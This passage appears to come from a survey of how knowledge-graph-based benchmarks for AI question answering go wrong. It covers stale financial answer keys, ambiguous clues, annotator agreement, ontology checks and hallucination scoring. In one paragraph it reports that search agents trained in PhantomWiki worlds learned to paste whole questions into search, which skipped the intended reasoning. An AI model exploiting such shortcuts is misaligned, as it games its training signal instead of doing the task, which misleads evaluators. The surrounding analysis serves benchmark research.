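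The ten attempts with tools could help find these questions. If most attempts give the same number and the key is a different number, the key is worth rechecking. If all ten attempts give different numbers, the question is more likely to be hard.

### Where the 86 errors came from

Lee and colleagues recruited seven annotators experienced in evaluating question-answering systems. For each question, the annotators saw the answer key, the chain of facts leading to it, the code and the supporting Wikipedia articles. The first author then reviewed their verdicts and made the final decision.

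| Source of the error | Finance | Security | Biochemistry | History | Geography | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated data | 22 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| Ambiguous description | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| Invention by the language model | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 19 |
| Wrong entity | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Fact moved from an intermediate entity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All errors | 35 | 13 | 16 | 11 | 11 | 86 |
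| Questions reviewed | 104 | 48 | 53 | 73 | 76 | 354 |
| Valid, % | 66.3 | 72.9 | 69.8 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 75.7 |

The 30 data errors arose at the first stage, when the program fetched the numbers. The other 56 errors concern which entity the question describes or what it states about that entity, so nearly two thirds of the errors would remain even if every database were perfect.

The paper also reports a validity of 84.2% "excluding" outdated data, but this figure counts the 30 questions as valid. Leaving them out gives 268 valid questions out of 324, or 82.7%.

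The true number of data errors may be higher than 30, because the annotation criteria didn't cover whether a number was current. Annotators had to judge whether the clues identified the right entity and whether the question was clear and free of false descriptions. One source for the security questions is a score for how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw. Its publisher updates the score daily, yet the annotators found only one data error in that domain. This may be because few questions use the score or because nobody looked it up again.

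Ambiguity may be undercounted too. The annotation tool displayed the intended entity beside the clues, which makes it harder to think of another entity that also fits.

Faulty matching to Wikidata may explain most of the nine wrong entities, though Lee and colleagues don't give a cause. Eight of the nine are in finance, security and biochemistry, where the program starts from an outside identifier, such as a stock ticker, and has to find the matching Wikidata entry. Geography has no errors of this kind, and its entities need no matching because they come straight from Wikidata. Nine cases are too few to be sure that matching is the cause.

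### Why financial answers age fastest

About 21% of the financial questions had wrong or outdated data, compared with 3% of the rest. Lee and colleagues attribute this to quarterly reporting. US companies file their figures with the SEC in a machine-readable format called XBRL, and each new report supersedes the last, whereas a value like Mount Fuji's elevation stays the same from quarter to quarter.

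Suppose a question describes a retailer and asks for its profit margin. The program divides profit by revenue from the latest report and stores the result. If the retailer files a new report three months later, an agent that correctly uses the new figures will get a different margin and be marked wrong, because the stored answer doesn't update with the live data. Answers in WebQSP also became outdated, although many took years.

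As with WebQSP, a date in the question, here the reporting period, would prevent most of this.

Some of the 22 figures may have been wrong from the start. The paper puts stale and incorrect data in one category, so there is no way to tell how many answers became outdated. The SEC's interface returns a company's past figures along with its latest ones, so even when the SEC's data is correct, a program can easily pick the wrong year or take a quarterly figure for an annual one.

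### How an edge changes meaning when a model puts it into words

Seven of the biochemistry errors came from clues that overstate what an edge means. Wikidata's "found in taxon" relation records that a compound was detected in a species or group of organisms, but the model rendered it as "produced by". Many of these edges come from the LOTUS project, which has contributed more than 750,000 pairs of molecules and organisms. *The LOTUS initiative for open knowledge management in natural products research* describes the pairs as linking molecules to the organisms "from which they were identified", which does not specify where the molecules were made.

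An organism can contain a compound that it ate or that microbes living inside it made. Pufferfish contain the poison tetrodotoxin, for example, but bacteria probably make it. The clue "produced by a pufferfish" would therefore probably be false, even though an edge linking the poison to the fish would be true.

The number in the answer key could still be correct. If the question asks for the mass of some quantity of tetrodotoxin, the program has the right molecule and formula. But the question describes a compound that the fish makes, and tetrodotoxin doesn't fit that description. Many agents would still choose tetrodotoxin, but a careful one with better information about the toxin than the question's writer had might rule it out.

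The four errors in the table's last category come from joining two edges. Wikidata correctly records that the Nufenen Pass in Switzerland lies in the Lepontine Alps and that the Lepontine Alps border the Uri Alps. Its elevation for the pass is also correct. But the question leaves out the Lepontine Alps and states that the pass itself "shares a boundary with the Uri Alps". Someone who takes this literally would look for a pass on the edge of the Uri Alps, such as the Furka Pass, and compute the answer from the wrong elevation.

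The model sometimes adds details that aren't in any edge. It described two unrelated capes as "twin headlands", and in questions comparing two entities, it attributed a property of one to the other.

The order of the checks helps explain why these errors got through. The program compares each clue with its edge and with Wikipedia before the model writes the question, and no later check compares the finished question with the clues. The model could therefore add "twin headlands" while writing the question, and no check would catch it. The "produced by" clues did go through the comparison, but their edges exist, so checking for an edge can't catch the error. A Wikipedia article that mentions both the compound and the organism may also have looked like sufficient support.

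### How often the annotators agreed

According to the paper, each question received two independent judgements, but its agreement figures cover only 159 of the 354. On those, the annotators agreed 76.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.30:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 23.9%, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff regards labels with an alpha below 0.667 as too unreliable to use without further review.

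Lee and colleagues reply that an alpha of 0.30 is typical when people look for fairly rare errors. Rarity explains only part of the low figure, through the large correction for chance when most questions are fine. If the annotators had rejected half the questions and still agreed 76.1% of the time, alpha would be about 0.52, which is also too low.

The published figures imply that each annotator rejected about 22% of the questions. On that basis, both rejected about 16 questions and disagreed on about 38 others. When one annotator rejected a question, the other agreed less than half the time.

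The error rate depends heavily on who settles the disagreements. It is about 10% if only the questions that both annotators rejected are counted, and about 34% if those that either rejected are counted. The paper's overall figure of 24.3% depends on the judgement of the first author, who also helped design the benchmark.

Agreement was lowest in biochemistry, with an alpha of 0.10. The annotators' expertise was in language and question answering, and someone without training in biochemistry could easily read "found in" and "produced by" as the same thing.

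### Low scores in a test without tools

Lee and colleagues tested six models on the 268 valid questions, three times each:

| Model | Entity identified, % | Answer correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.5 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.8 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 70.6 | 6.8 |

The differences among the top three models could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of the six, came out in February 2026, so the table doesn't show what current models can do.

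It may not show what these six models could do as research agents either. They were prompted to think step by step and return an entity and a number. Neither the prompt nor the listed settings mention a browser or a code interpreter, so the models probably answered from memory. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is finding the numbers and calculating with them. That is unsurprising without tools, since a model can recognise a company from three clues without remembering its latest revenue.

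The scores by domain fit this explanation. On average, the six models correctly answered 25% of the questions in history and 22% in biochemistry, but only 6% in finance and 2% in security. Dates and molecular properties appear in many training texts, whereas the severity score of a particular software flaw may appear in very few. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the obscurity of these sources lowers the scores.

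Scores also fall as questions become more complex. The paper measures complexity as the number of entities an agent must identify plus the number of properties it must look up. Average accuracy was 18.8% on questions with a total of two, 11.1% with three and 7.4% with four or more. In finance, accuracy hardly changed (6.0%, 6.1% and 4.8%), possibly because needing more numbers makes little difference if a model doesn't know any of them.

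### Would recomputing, uniqueness queries or a second model help?

DRBencher keeps the formula for each question, so a program could prevent outdated answers by fetching the current numbers and recomputing the answer key before every test. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, works this way. It stores each question with a label for how often the answer should change, from daily to never, and a program that computes the answer. It also records the exact request used to fetch each value, so anyone can trace an answer to its source.

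Recomputing answers from live data helps only if the question asks for the latest figure. A model tested in March and another tested in June are also graded against different answer keys. If the program picked the wrong figure the first time, it will probably do so again. Even if recomputing fixed all 30 data errors, validity would rise only to the 84.2% that Lee and colleagues report.

Another approach is to fix the date of the data. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two dated copies of Wikidata, such as those from May and August 2025, and asks only about facts that appear in the later copy but not the earlier one. Anyone with the same copies can rebuild the answer key. But a fact that is new to Wikidata isn't necessarily new to the world. For example, a volunteer may have added the birthplace of a nineteenth-century person in July. The answers also still go out of date unless the questions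 include the date.

For the 24 ambiguous descriptions, the program could turn the clues back into a query and keep a question only if exactly one entity matches. This would take little extra work because the program already has the edges, and it would be more reliable than asking a model whether a description is ambiguous. But the query would miss a second volcano that fits all three clues if Wikidata lacks one of the facts. It could also miss ambiguity in the question's wording, because it tests the edges and the agent sees only the text. For the Nufenen Pass, the query would use the full chain through the Lepontine Alps, which the question leaves out.

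If recomputing fixed every data error and uniqueness queries removed every ambiguous question, about one in ten of the remaining questions (32 of 330) would still be faulty. Most of those 32 have wording errors.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using gpt-oss-120b both to write and to filter the questions creates a blind spot, and they suggest combining several models. A judge from another model family is less likely to share the question-writing model's tendencies, but it could still accept "produced by" in place of "found in", since people confuse the two as well. It would do better if given Wikidata's definition of the relation along with the clue. It would also need the finished question, because "twin headlands" appeared there.

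Fixed wording might work better for the biochemistry errors. If every "found in taxon" edge became "has been found in [organism]", the model could not overstate it in the clue. The model could still change the phrase when it combined the clues, so the program would have to check that the phrase was still there. The questions would sound stiffer, but this wording could have prevented most or all of the seven errors.

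## Questions about the contents of a given graph: UniProt, city models and fictional worlds

If Wikidata listed the wrong height for Mount Fuji, DRBencher's answer key for the air pressure at the summit would be wrong too, because the question is about the real mountain. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by giving the model access to the graph and asking only about its contents, so a false edge doesn't make the answer key wrong. The model can query the graph, write a query for a program to run later, or read documents that cover every edge.

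Suppose again that the Dray really drains into a marsh, although the river graph has an edge from the Dray to Lake Tessen. The correct answer to "According to this graph, which rivers flow directly into Lake Tessen?" is still the Marn and the Dray, because the question is about the graph's contents. Missing edges are harmless for the same reason. The graph has no edge from the Wenn to Lake Tessen, so the Wenn doesn't belong in the answer. The closed-world reading is also safe, because the database holds all the records the question is about.

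An answer is therefore true exactly when it agrees with the graph, provided the prompt makes clear that the model should answer from the graph. But the question's wording may still not match the query, and the query may compute something its author didn't intend.

### Seven templates for UniProt

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) studied automatic checks for AI agents that answer questions by querying a knowledge graph. The checks come from the graph's ontology, a formal description of its types and relations, which might state, for example, that only people have birth dates. To measure how often the checks are right, the team needed questions with known answers.

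The main question set comes from Swiss-Prot, the part of the protein database UniProt that curators review by hand. Seven templates cover tasks from looking up a single fact to joining, filtering and counting many. Each question has a stored SPARQL query whose result is the answer key. The test set has 210 questions, of which 140 need more than a lookup. The agents run their own SPARQL queries on the same data, and a program scores their answers by exact match.

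UniProt contains some contradictions, but they don't affect the answer keys. For example, its ontology allows only one value for a certain property, but 82 entries have two different values. Either the ontology is wrong or some of the values are. A question about that property would have both values in its key, and an agent that queries the graph would find both.

### Running the other readings of a question

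The main risk is that a question has more than one reasonable reading, so the program also runs queries for other plausible readings, such as one that includes narrower classes or one that follows a membership relation through several steps. If the answer changes, the wording must make the intended reading explicit; otherwise, the program doesn't generate the question.

In the river graph, "flow into" could mean directly or by way of other rivers. The guard would run both versions:

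| Question | Direct edges only | Chains of any length | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rivers flow into Lake Tessen? | Marn, Dray | Marn, Dray, Iven, Orrel | Add "directly" or drop the question |
| Which rivers flow into the Marn? | Iven, Orrel | Iven, Orrel | Keep the question |

The wording is equally vague in both rows, but the vagueness affects the answer only in the first. If someone adds a brook that flows into the Iven, the question about the Marn becomes ambiguous too, so the guard has to run again after every update. It also covers only the readings its developers thought of, so it wouldn't reveal a relation they had misunderstood.

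A second check does test the wording. Orzechowski and colleagues gave an independent language-model agent the text of 30 sampled questions without the stored queries. The agent wrote its own queries and reproduced all 30 answers. This is stronger evidence than KGQAGen's comparison of a query with the same model's answer, but with only 30 questions, the true success rate could be as low as 88%. The sample also came from an earlier version of the question set, and they made the more complex templates harder in up to two rounds during development.

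Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each matched the final answer key about 96% of the time. A model would rarely match a wrong key unless it made the same mistake as the template's author, so probably no more than about 4% of the keys are wrong.

An audit supports this. Two annotators examined 64 answers from four graphs that the scoring program had marked wrong, and they agreed on the cause for 41. Only one of these involved a faulty question or answer key, even though faulty keys should be most common among answers marked wrong. Another was due to a fault in the scoring program.

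Scores were far lower on questions written by people. On 170 UniProt questions published by the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, Sonnet 5.5 got 11.8% right and the open model Qwen3.8-27B got 9.0%. These questions may be harder, but they also didn't go through the ambiguity guard, and exact match can reject a reasonable answer if the question doesn't specify which details to return. The audit covered only the generated questions, so it isn't clear how many of these failures were model errors. Either way, a score of 96% on the seven templates doesn't mean that an agent can answer the questions biologists ask.

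### Can an ontology catch a faulty template?

Ontology checks on a benchmark's stored queries can catch type errors, but they miss a query that answers the wrong question with valid types. Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate this with an invented graph about Dublin. If the question is when Dublin was founded and the query looks up the city's birth date, the check flags it, because cities don't have birth dates. But the check passes a query that returns people born in Dublin when the question is who founded the city, because people can be born in cities and so every type fits.

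The team measured this by altering correct queries. In 245 cases, the alteration kept the query's form but changed its meaning and answer, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum. Neither UniProt's published ontology nor one the team derived from the data caught any of these.

On the agents' real answers, the published ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong ones and 16.8% of the correct ones, barely better than chance. Most of the false alarms in the audit involved a term the ontology doesn't declare. Most of the others came from a closed-world reading, which treats an unrecorded type as a violation. The ontology derived from the data raised fewer false alarms (3.5%) but caught only 8.2% of the wrong answers.

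A language model that reads the question alongside the query seems more useful for checking templates. Used this way, Sonnet 5.5 caught 98.7% of the altered queries in a test set and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the correct ones. At that rate, there would be about ten false alarms in a benchmark with 84 templates, few enough for a person to review. Natural mistakes may be harder to spot. When each agent's own model judged the agent's real answers, it caught only 40% of the wrong ones.

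### City graphs that keep their sources apart

In *AuthentiCity*, Nguyen, Arzoumanidis and Dehbi (2026) built a benchmark with 84 templates on graphs of Hamburg, Helsinki, Zurich, New York and Tokyo. The graphs cover 3.6 million buildings and combine official 3D city models with volunteer-maintained OpenStreetMap data. The Hamburg graph also includes roof materials that an image-recognition model predicted from aerial photographs.

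The graphs store each source's values separately, so one building can have two heights or two roof materials. OpenStreetMap and the image model both give a roof material for 3,641 buildings in Hamburg, and they agree on 75.2% of them. Many of the other 900 or so probably have at least one wrong label. But a question about which material OpenStreetMap lists still has a correct answer key, because the question names its source.

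The 84 templates produce 1,394 questions, each with a Cypher query based on a handwritten pattern. The tested models get a text description of the graph's structure and write a query, which they can't run themselves and a program runs afterwards. The graph has no answer to 153 questions, which the model should decline to answer.

Every question has to pass five automatic checks:

1. The stored query runs without an error.
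2. Three runs give identical results.
3. The result isn't empty, unless the template allows that.
4. If the question has no answer, a guard query finds no record of the requested information.
5. Whenever the team rebuilds the graph, a program recomputes every answer, and any change leads to a new version of the benchmark.

The fourth check is only as reliable as its guard query. For a question about renovation dates, the guard counts buildings that have a property called `renovation_year` and must find none, but the graph could store the same information under another name. Helsinki's graph, for instance, stores the year of construction under the Finnish word *valmistunut* ("completed"). A guard that searched for `construction_year` would find nothing, although 1,752 buildings have the information.

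### What three identical runs cannot reveal

People also reviewed 282 of the questions by hand and found a defect in a rule for deciding which objects are near each other. All the automatic checks had missed it, and the team fixed it before release. Nguyen and colleagues don't describe the defect, but a mistake with units could cause a similar one. New York's source data is in feet, and the team converts it to metres. If a query for buildings within 100 metres used unconverted coordinates, it would search within 100 feet. It would still run without an error, return a plausible list and give the same result every time.

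Repeating a query shows only whether its result is stable. It might catch, for example, a query that returns one of two equally tall buildings at random, but not one that consistently computes the wrong thing.

It can even pass an ambiguous question. One sample question asks for the tallest building in an area. If two buildings tie, the stored query picks the one whose identifier comes first, so the result never varies. But the question doesn't mention this rule, and a model that returns the other building gets no credit. A guard like the one for UniProt could catch this by running the query again without the tie-break and checking for more than one answer.

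Another sample query may contain a defect. Tokyo's data uses 9999 and −9999 as placeholders for unknown heights. The query for the average height of a city's buildings excludes only values of −999 or less, so it would treat a building with the positive placeholder as almost ten kilometres tall. A hundred such buildings would raise Tokyo's average by about half a metre. The query is fine if only the negative placeholder occurs among the building heights. Checking the tallest buildings would show whether the positive one occurs too, which three identical runs can't show.

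Faults in the database software can also cause errors. Orzechowski and colleagues report that known faults in the software behind one of their other graphs could affect 20 questions, though leaving these out made little difference to the scores. If the agent uses the same software as the answer key, both can get the same wrong result, which then looks correct. Running the queries on a different database program would expose this.

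Manual review works better if it covers every template. AuthentiCity's 12 spatial templates produce 462 questions, so a defect in one template could affect dozens of questions, and a 20% sample would almost certainly include some of them. But the six templates about incomplete data average only four questions each. If reviewers pick 20% of the questions in each category at random, they have roughly a 40% chance of missing a particular one of these templates entirely. Checking one question per template would take only 84 reviews, and reviewers could spend the rest of their time on unusual cases.

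### When a correct query scores zero

Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered 54–69% of the answerable questions in the public part of AuthentiCity, depending on the city, and scored 42–60% on held-out templates. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, scored 6–21% across both parts and never declined an unanswerable question. Most of Sonnet's failures were queries that ran but returned the wrong result, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as errors of meaning.

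Some of them may be formatting errors. The scoring program compares whole rows of results and marks an answer wrong if it has an extra column. The answer key for the tallest building contains both an identifier and a height, but the question asks only which building it is. The key for average height has two decimal places, but the program compares numbers to six places, so an unrounded average would fail. These rules are fair only if the prompt explains them, and the sample questions don't explain them.

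The same problem affects a question about how many buildings in Hamburg have a given roof material. The image model's predictions cover only 50.2% of the buildings, so the answer key gives the count, the number of buildings with a prediction, the total number of buildings and the percentage covered. This is sensible, because the count alone would suggest that every building had been checked. But a model could account for the missing data by reporting just the count and the percentage, and still get no credit.

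### PhantomWiki: a world with nothing outside the graph

In *PhantomWiki*, Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) go further and invent the world that the graph describes. Their program generates family trees, adds friendships at random, and gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. Fixed templates turn these facts into short articles, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." The team tried having a language model write the articles instead, but the model introduced factual errors.

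A grammar then builds questions by nesting one phrase inside another, such as "the nephew of the friend of David". It also builds a matching query for each question in Prolog, a language for logical inference. Prolog finds David's friends, then their siblings, then the siblings' sons, and returns everyone who fits. The model receives only the articles and has to list all the answers.

No edge can be false, missing or out of date, because there is no real David to compare the graph with. In the notation of Razniewski and colleagues, the graph K and the ideal graph Kⁱ are the same. The closed-world reading holds by definition, even where it sounds absurd. One worked example in the prompts states that "Ricardo Hackworth has no mother", because his article doesn't mention one.

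The wording can still be wrong. In everyday English, your husband's sister's son is your nephew, but PhantomWiki's rule counts only the sons of your own siblings. The prompts with worked examples explain some relations this way, but the shortest prompts don't. A model given those could lose credit for using the everyday meaning. Repeated names could also cause trouble, as they did for films in MetaQA, but Gong and colleagues gave every person in their experiments a unique name.

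The program can generate 100,000 people with articles and questions in under six minutes on eight processor cores, so each test can use a new world. The team varied the number of people to make information harder to find, and the length of the questions to make the reasoning harder. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 under the better prompt for each method:

| People in the world | All articles in the prompt | One search | Repeated searches |
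|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 20.5% | 38.7% |
| 500 | 41.0% | 13.6% | 37.4% |
| 5,000 | Too long for the prompt | 10.1% | 36.9% |

A single search does badly because the question doesn't name everyone involved. A search for the nephew of David's friend can find David's article, but the friend's name appears only inside it. Repeated searches let the model read that article first and then look up the friend, so the size of the world matters much less. Longer questions lowered the scores of all the models and methods tested. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

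### What a fictional world leaves out

A PhantomWiki score doesn't measure what a model knows about the real world. It also doesn't measure how well the model copes with varied language, conflicting sources or missing information, because the articles contain none of these. A low score is also hard to interpret. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that the reasoning may be too difficult, or the model may lack the background knowledge it normally relies on.

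To separate these explanations, they took part of Wikidata and made two copies of it, one with the real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, for example, and Toronto became Metrovale. They generated matching documents and questions for both copies and defined the knowledge advantage as

KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is a model's score with real names and P_S its score with invented ones. Without documents, models had an F1 of about 20% on the real names and almost zero on the invented names, so KA was about 20 points. A single search didn't reduce the gap. Alternating between searching and reasoning reduced it by 5 points for GPT-5-mini and 10 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. When the models received all the relevant documents, they did as well or better with invented names, possibly because they had no memories to distract them.

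The same question about real names can therefore be about the world or about the documents. If a model answers from memory, an error in Wikidata makes the answer key wrong. If the model is given documents generated from Wikidata, the key is right even where Wikidata is wrong, but a model that remembers the true fact may still give it and be marked wrong. Invented names remove this conflict between memory and the documents.

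Generating a new world prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still be trained on similar questions. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on PhantomWiki questions and tested them on real-world benchmarks. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, improved its F1 by 56–131% relative to its scores before training. A model trained this way has an advantage on PhantomWiki over one that has never seen its templates, but at least part of what it learns also helps on other benchmarks.

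Models can also learn shortcuts. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026), by a related team, trained search agents in PhantomWiki worlds and added conditions to the questions to make them harder, such as asking for the friend of Alice's parent whose hobby is falconry. Instead, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, because a rare hobby was often enough to find the right article. The answer keys were correct, but the agents no longer had to work out who Alice's parent was.

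## Free-text answers scored against a graph: KGHaluBench and a study of what models know

PhantomWiki is easy to score because nothing exists outside its graph. A free-text answer about the real world is harder to score. If the prompt is "Tell me about Robin Williams", a model may make thirty statements about the actor, and the graph may cover only ten. Each statement is supported if the graph contains or implies it, contradicted if the graph conflicts with it, and absent if the graph does neither.

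The comparison can run in two directions. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) check whether an answer contains facts from a graph. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) do something similar with facts from a collection of texts, but they also check whether the texts support the answer's statements. Gaps in the reference matter most in this second direction, because a model can lose credit for correct statements that the reference doesn't include.

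### How one missing edge changes a score

Suppose a model makes five statements about the river valley, where "flows into" always means directly:

| Statement | In the world | Compared with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The Marn flows into Lake Tessen | True | Supported |
| The Dray flows into Lake Tessen | True | Supported |
| The Iven flows into the Marn | True | Supported |
| The Wenn flows into Lake Tessen | True | Absent |
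| The Orrel flows into Lake Tessen | False | Contradicted |

The last row needs an extra rule that a river can flow into only one body of water. Without it, the graph's edge from the Orrel to the Marn would not conflict with the statement, so the statement would also count as absent.

Four of the five statements are true, so the correct score is 80%. Under the closed-world reading, the statement about the Wenn counts as an error and the score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Under the open-world reading, the scorer leaves that statement out and the score is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

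The open-world score looks better here, but it is easy to abuse. If the model adds ten invented rivers, only 4 of its 15 statements are true (27%), and the closed-world score falls to 20%. The open-world score stays at 75% because the graph has no edges for the invented rivers, so the scorer excludes all ten.

One compromise is to treat only some relations as complete, which Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) call the local closed-world reading in *ClosureBench*. Under this reading, the ten invented rivers would count as errors only if someone had declared "flows into" complete, and then the true statement about the Wenn would count as an error too.

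Some scoring programs mix the readings. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, which compares medical answers with UMLS, a graph of 3.4 million medical concepts. GPT-4o splits an answer into claims, and FAITH sets aside any claim with a term it can't match to UMLS. If it matches both terms, it scores the claim by the shortest path between them, so a true claim with no direct edge in the graph can get a low score because the path is roundabout. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal fact-checking, objects to treating such scores as evidence that a claim is false when the graph may lack the path.

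FAITH's scores for whole answers still correlated fairly well (0.70) with the ratings of 20 clinicians. FAITH was less reliable on single claims, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59 when identifying the claim that clinicians considered most wrong.

### How KGHaluBench builds a question

KGHaluBench measures hallucination, the tendency of models to write fluent but false statements. Its program draws random entities from Wikidata and keeps those of suitable types, such as people, businesses and paintings. It tries the rarer types first because people would otherwise dominate the sample.

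The program then collects the entity's edges and removes relations that make poor questions, such as images, given names and official websites. It picks three of the remaining edges at random, or moves on to another entity if there are fewer than three. For Robin Williams, the relations might be occupation, place of birth and children. The program uses a template to write a prompt for an overview of about 200 words that includes these details, and adds "(1951–2014)" to distinguish him from others with the same name.

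Random questions vary in difficulty, so Robertson and colleagues estimate it with

Q_d = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − P)))

where Q is the average difficulty of the three relations, P is the entity's popularity and α sets the steepness of the curve. Popularity combines the type of entity with seven statistics, including page views, the length of the Wikipedia article and the number of Wikidata statements. The weights come from the results of 34 models on 1,500 questions each. A model's weighted accuracy is its accuracy multiplied by the difficulty of its questions relative to the average.

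This adjustment made little difference, reducing the typical variation between runs from 2.57 to 2.45 percentage points. The estimated difficulty correlated only moderately (−0.40) with how well models did on a question.

### The two-stage check

In the first stage, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, checks whether the response declines to answer. A response that declines gets one point out of three. Otherwise, a program scores the response against the entity's Wikipedia description, giving 70% of the weight to similarity of meaning, measured with an embedding model, and 30% to shared words. A response that scores below a threshold counts as a hallucination about the entity and gets no points.

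The second stage checks the response for the three facts, which are worth one point each. A language model turns each edge into a sentence, and an entailment classifier labels the response as implying that sentence, contradicting it or doing neither. If the classifier finds no entailment, Llama 3.1 8B decides whether the response states the fact, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. If Llama finds the fact but the classifier found a contradiction, a third model, Mistral 7B, decides. This happened for about 1% of facts.

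The breadth hallucination rate, Halu_BOK, is the share of attempted answers that fail the first stage. The depth hallucination rate, Halu_DOK, is the share of facts that are wrong or missing in the answers that pass.

Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in ten runs of 150 questions. Here are eight of them:

| Model | Weighted accuracy, % | Declined, % | Breadth rate, % | Depth rate, % |
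|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4 | 63.7 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.6 | 0.3 | 10.8 | 28.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.4 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 13.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 29.5 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 | 31.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 2.5 | 60.2 | 51.7 |

The point for declining has a large effect at the bottom of the table. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B passed the first stage equally often (38.8%) and got about the same share of facts right. Llama scored nine points higher almost entirely because it declined more often. A model that declined every question would score about 33%, which is higher than the scores of six of the 25 models. Some credit for admitting ignorance is reasonable, but it means weighted accuracy doesn't measure only knowledge.

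### What KGHaluBench counts as a hallucination

The depth rate treats an omitted fact like a false one. If a response correctly gives Robin Williams' occupation and birthplace but leaves out his children, the benchmark records one hallucinated fact. Robertson and colleagues report that about 40% of responses from the stronger models contain a single hallucinated fact. Some of these are probably omissions, but the paper doesn't separate omissions from false statements.

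Apart from the rough comparison with Wikipedia, the benchmark also doesn't check anything in a response beyond the three facts. True additions therefore don't lower the score, even if Wikidata lacks them. Most false additions don't lower it either, so a model could invent two awards and a film and still get full marks.

Missing edges matter less here than in the river example, but wrong and stale edges still produce wrong marks. Relations with several values can also produce them, as with Michelangelo's profession in LAMA. If the program picks "screenwriter" for Robin Williams, a response that calls him an actor and comedian may get no credit.

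Nine master's and doctoral students tested the checker by answering 900 questions of the kind it has to decide. On the first stage, the students agreed with the checker 78.0% of the time at the threshold that Robertson and colleagues favour. The paper's headline figure of 79.2% comes from a stricter threshold. The published precision and recall imply that the favoured threshold wrongly rejected 11 of 205 good responses and let through 98 of 290 that were about something else. Robertson and colleagues accept letting off-topic responses through because they should do badly on the facts. But those responses then raise the depth rate, when they should count towards the breadth rate.

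Agreement was 87.7% for the second stage. If the checker misjudges 12.3% of correct facts, about a third of perfect responses would appear to contain at least one hallucinated fact. The students judged only whether a response stated a fact from Wikidata, so neither agreement figure measures whether Wikidata was right.

### *Beyond Questions* lets the model choose the facts

Giordano and Razniewski wanted to avoid testing only the facts that a benchmark maker thought to ask about. Their benchmark, BeQu, gives a model the name of an entity and asks for everything it knows about it, as a list of triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more triples for very popular entities, 5 or 10 for obscure ones, and an empty list if the model doesn't know the entity.

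The 10,000 entities are random Wikipedia titles that passed checks on length, number of Wikidata statements and suitability. Each entity's reference is its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, not a validated graph. To measure precision, a program retrieves the ten most relevant passages for each of the model's triples, and Google's Gemma 4 26B labels the triple entailed, contradicted or neutral. To measure recall, Llama 4 Scout extracts triples from the reference, and Gemma judges whether the model's triples imply each one.

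The main experiment covered 500 entities and 20 models. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 0.378, with 67.1% precision and 26.4% recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were statistically tied with it. No model's recall exceeded 35%, though this partly reflects which facts the models included in their answers. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% between its low and high reasoning settings, mainly because it listed about twice as many triples.

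### The 131,636 unconfirmed statements

Giordano and Razniewski also analysed the 131,636 triples that Gemma labelled neutral or contradicted. They report contradiction rates of 7.0% for precision and 5.9% for recall, but these are not shares of the 131,636. Each of the 20 models had 1,000 triples judged per direction in each of five runs, which makes 100,000 judgements per direction:

| | Precision | Recall |
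|---|---|---|
| Source of the triples | The model's answer | The reference |
| Entailed | 49.2% | 19.2% |
| Neutral | 43.8% | 74.9% |
| Contradicted | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Unconfirmed triples | 50,839 | 80,797 |

Among the unconfirmed triples, contradictions make up about 14% for precision and 7% for recall. Most of the 131,636 triples are facts from the reference, not statements by the models, and a neutral label on one of these facts usually means that the model didn't mention it.

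The 43.8% figure matters most for missing facts. Giordano and Razniewski classify neutral labels as limitations of the benchmark and contradictions as model errors. In one case, a model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, but the retrieved passages mentioned only Kolkata, the larger city. The reference is also far from complete. In a test on 100 entities, 20 web documents contained only 41% of the information found in 200 documents.

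Entities can also be missing from a much larger reference because it is incomplete. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a graph of 38 million triples generated by a language model. Most of the graph's entities that were missing from Wikidata turned out to be real.

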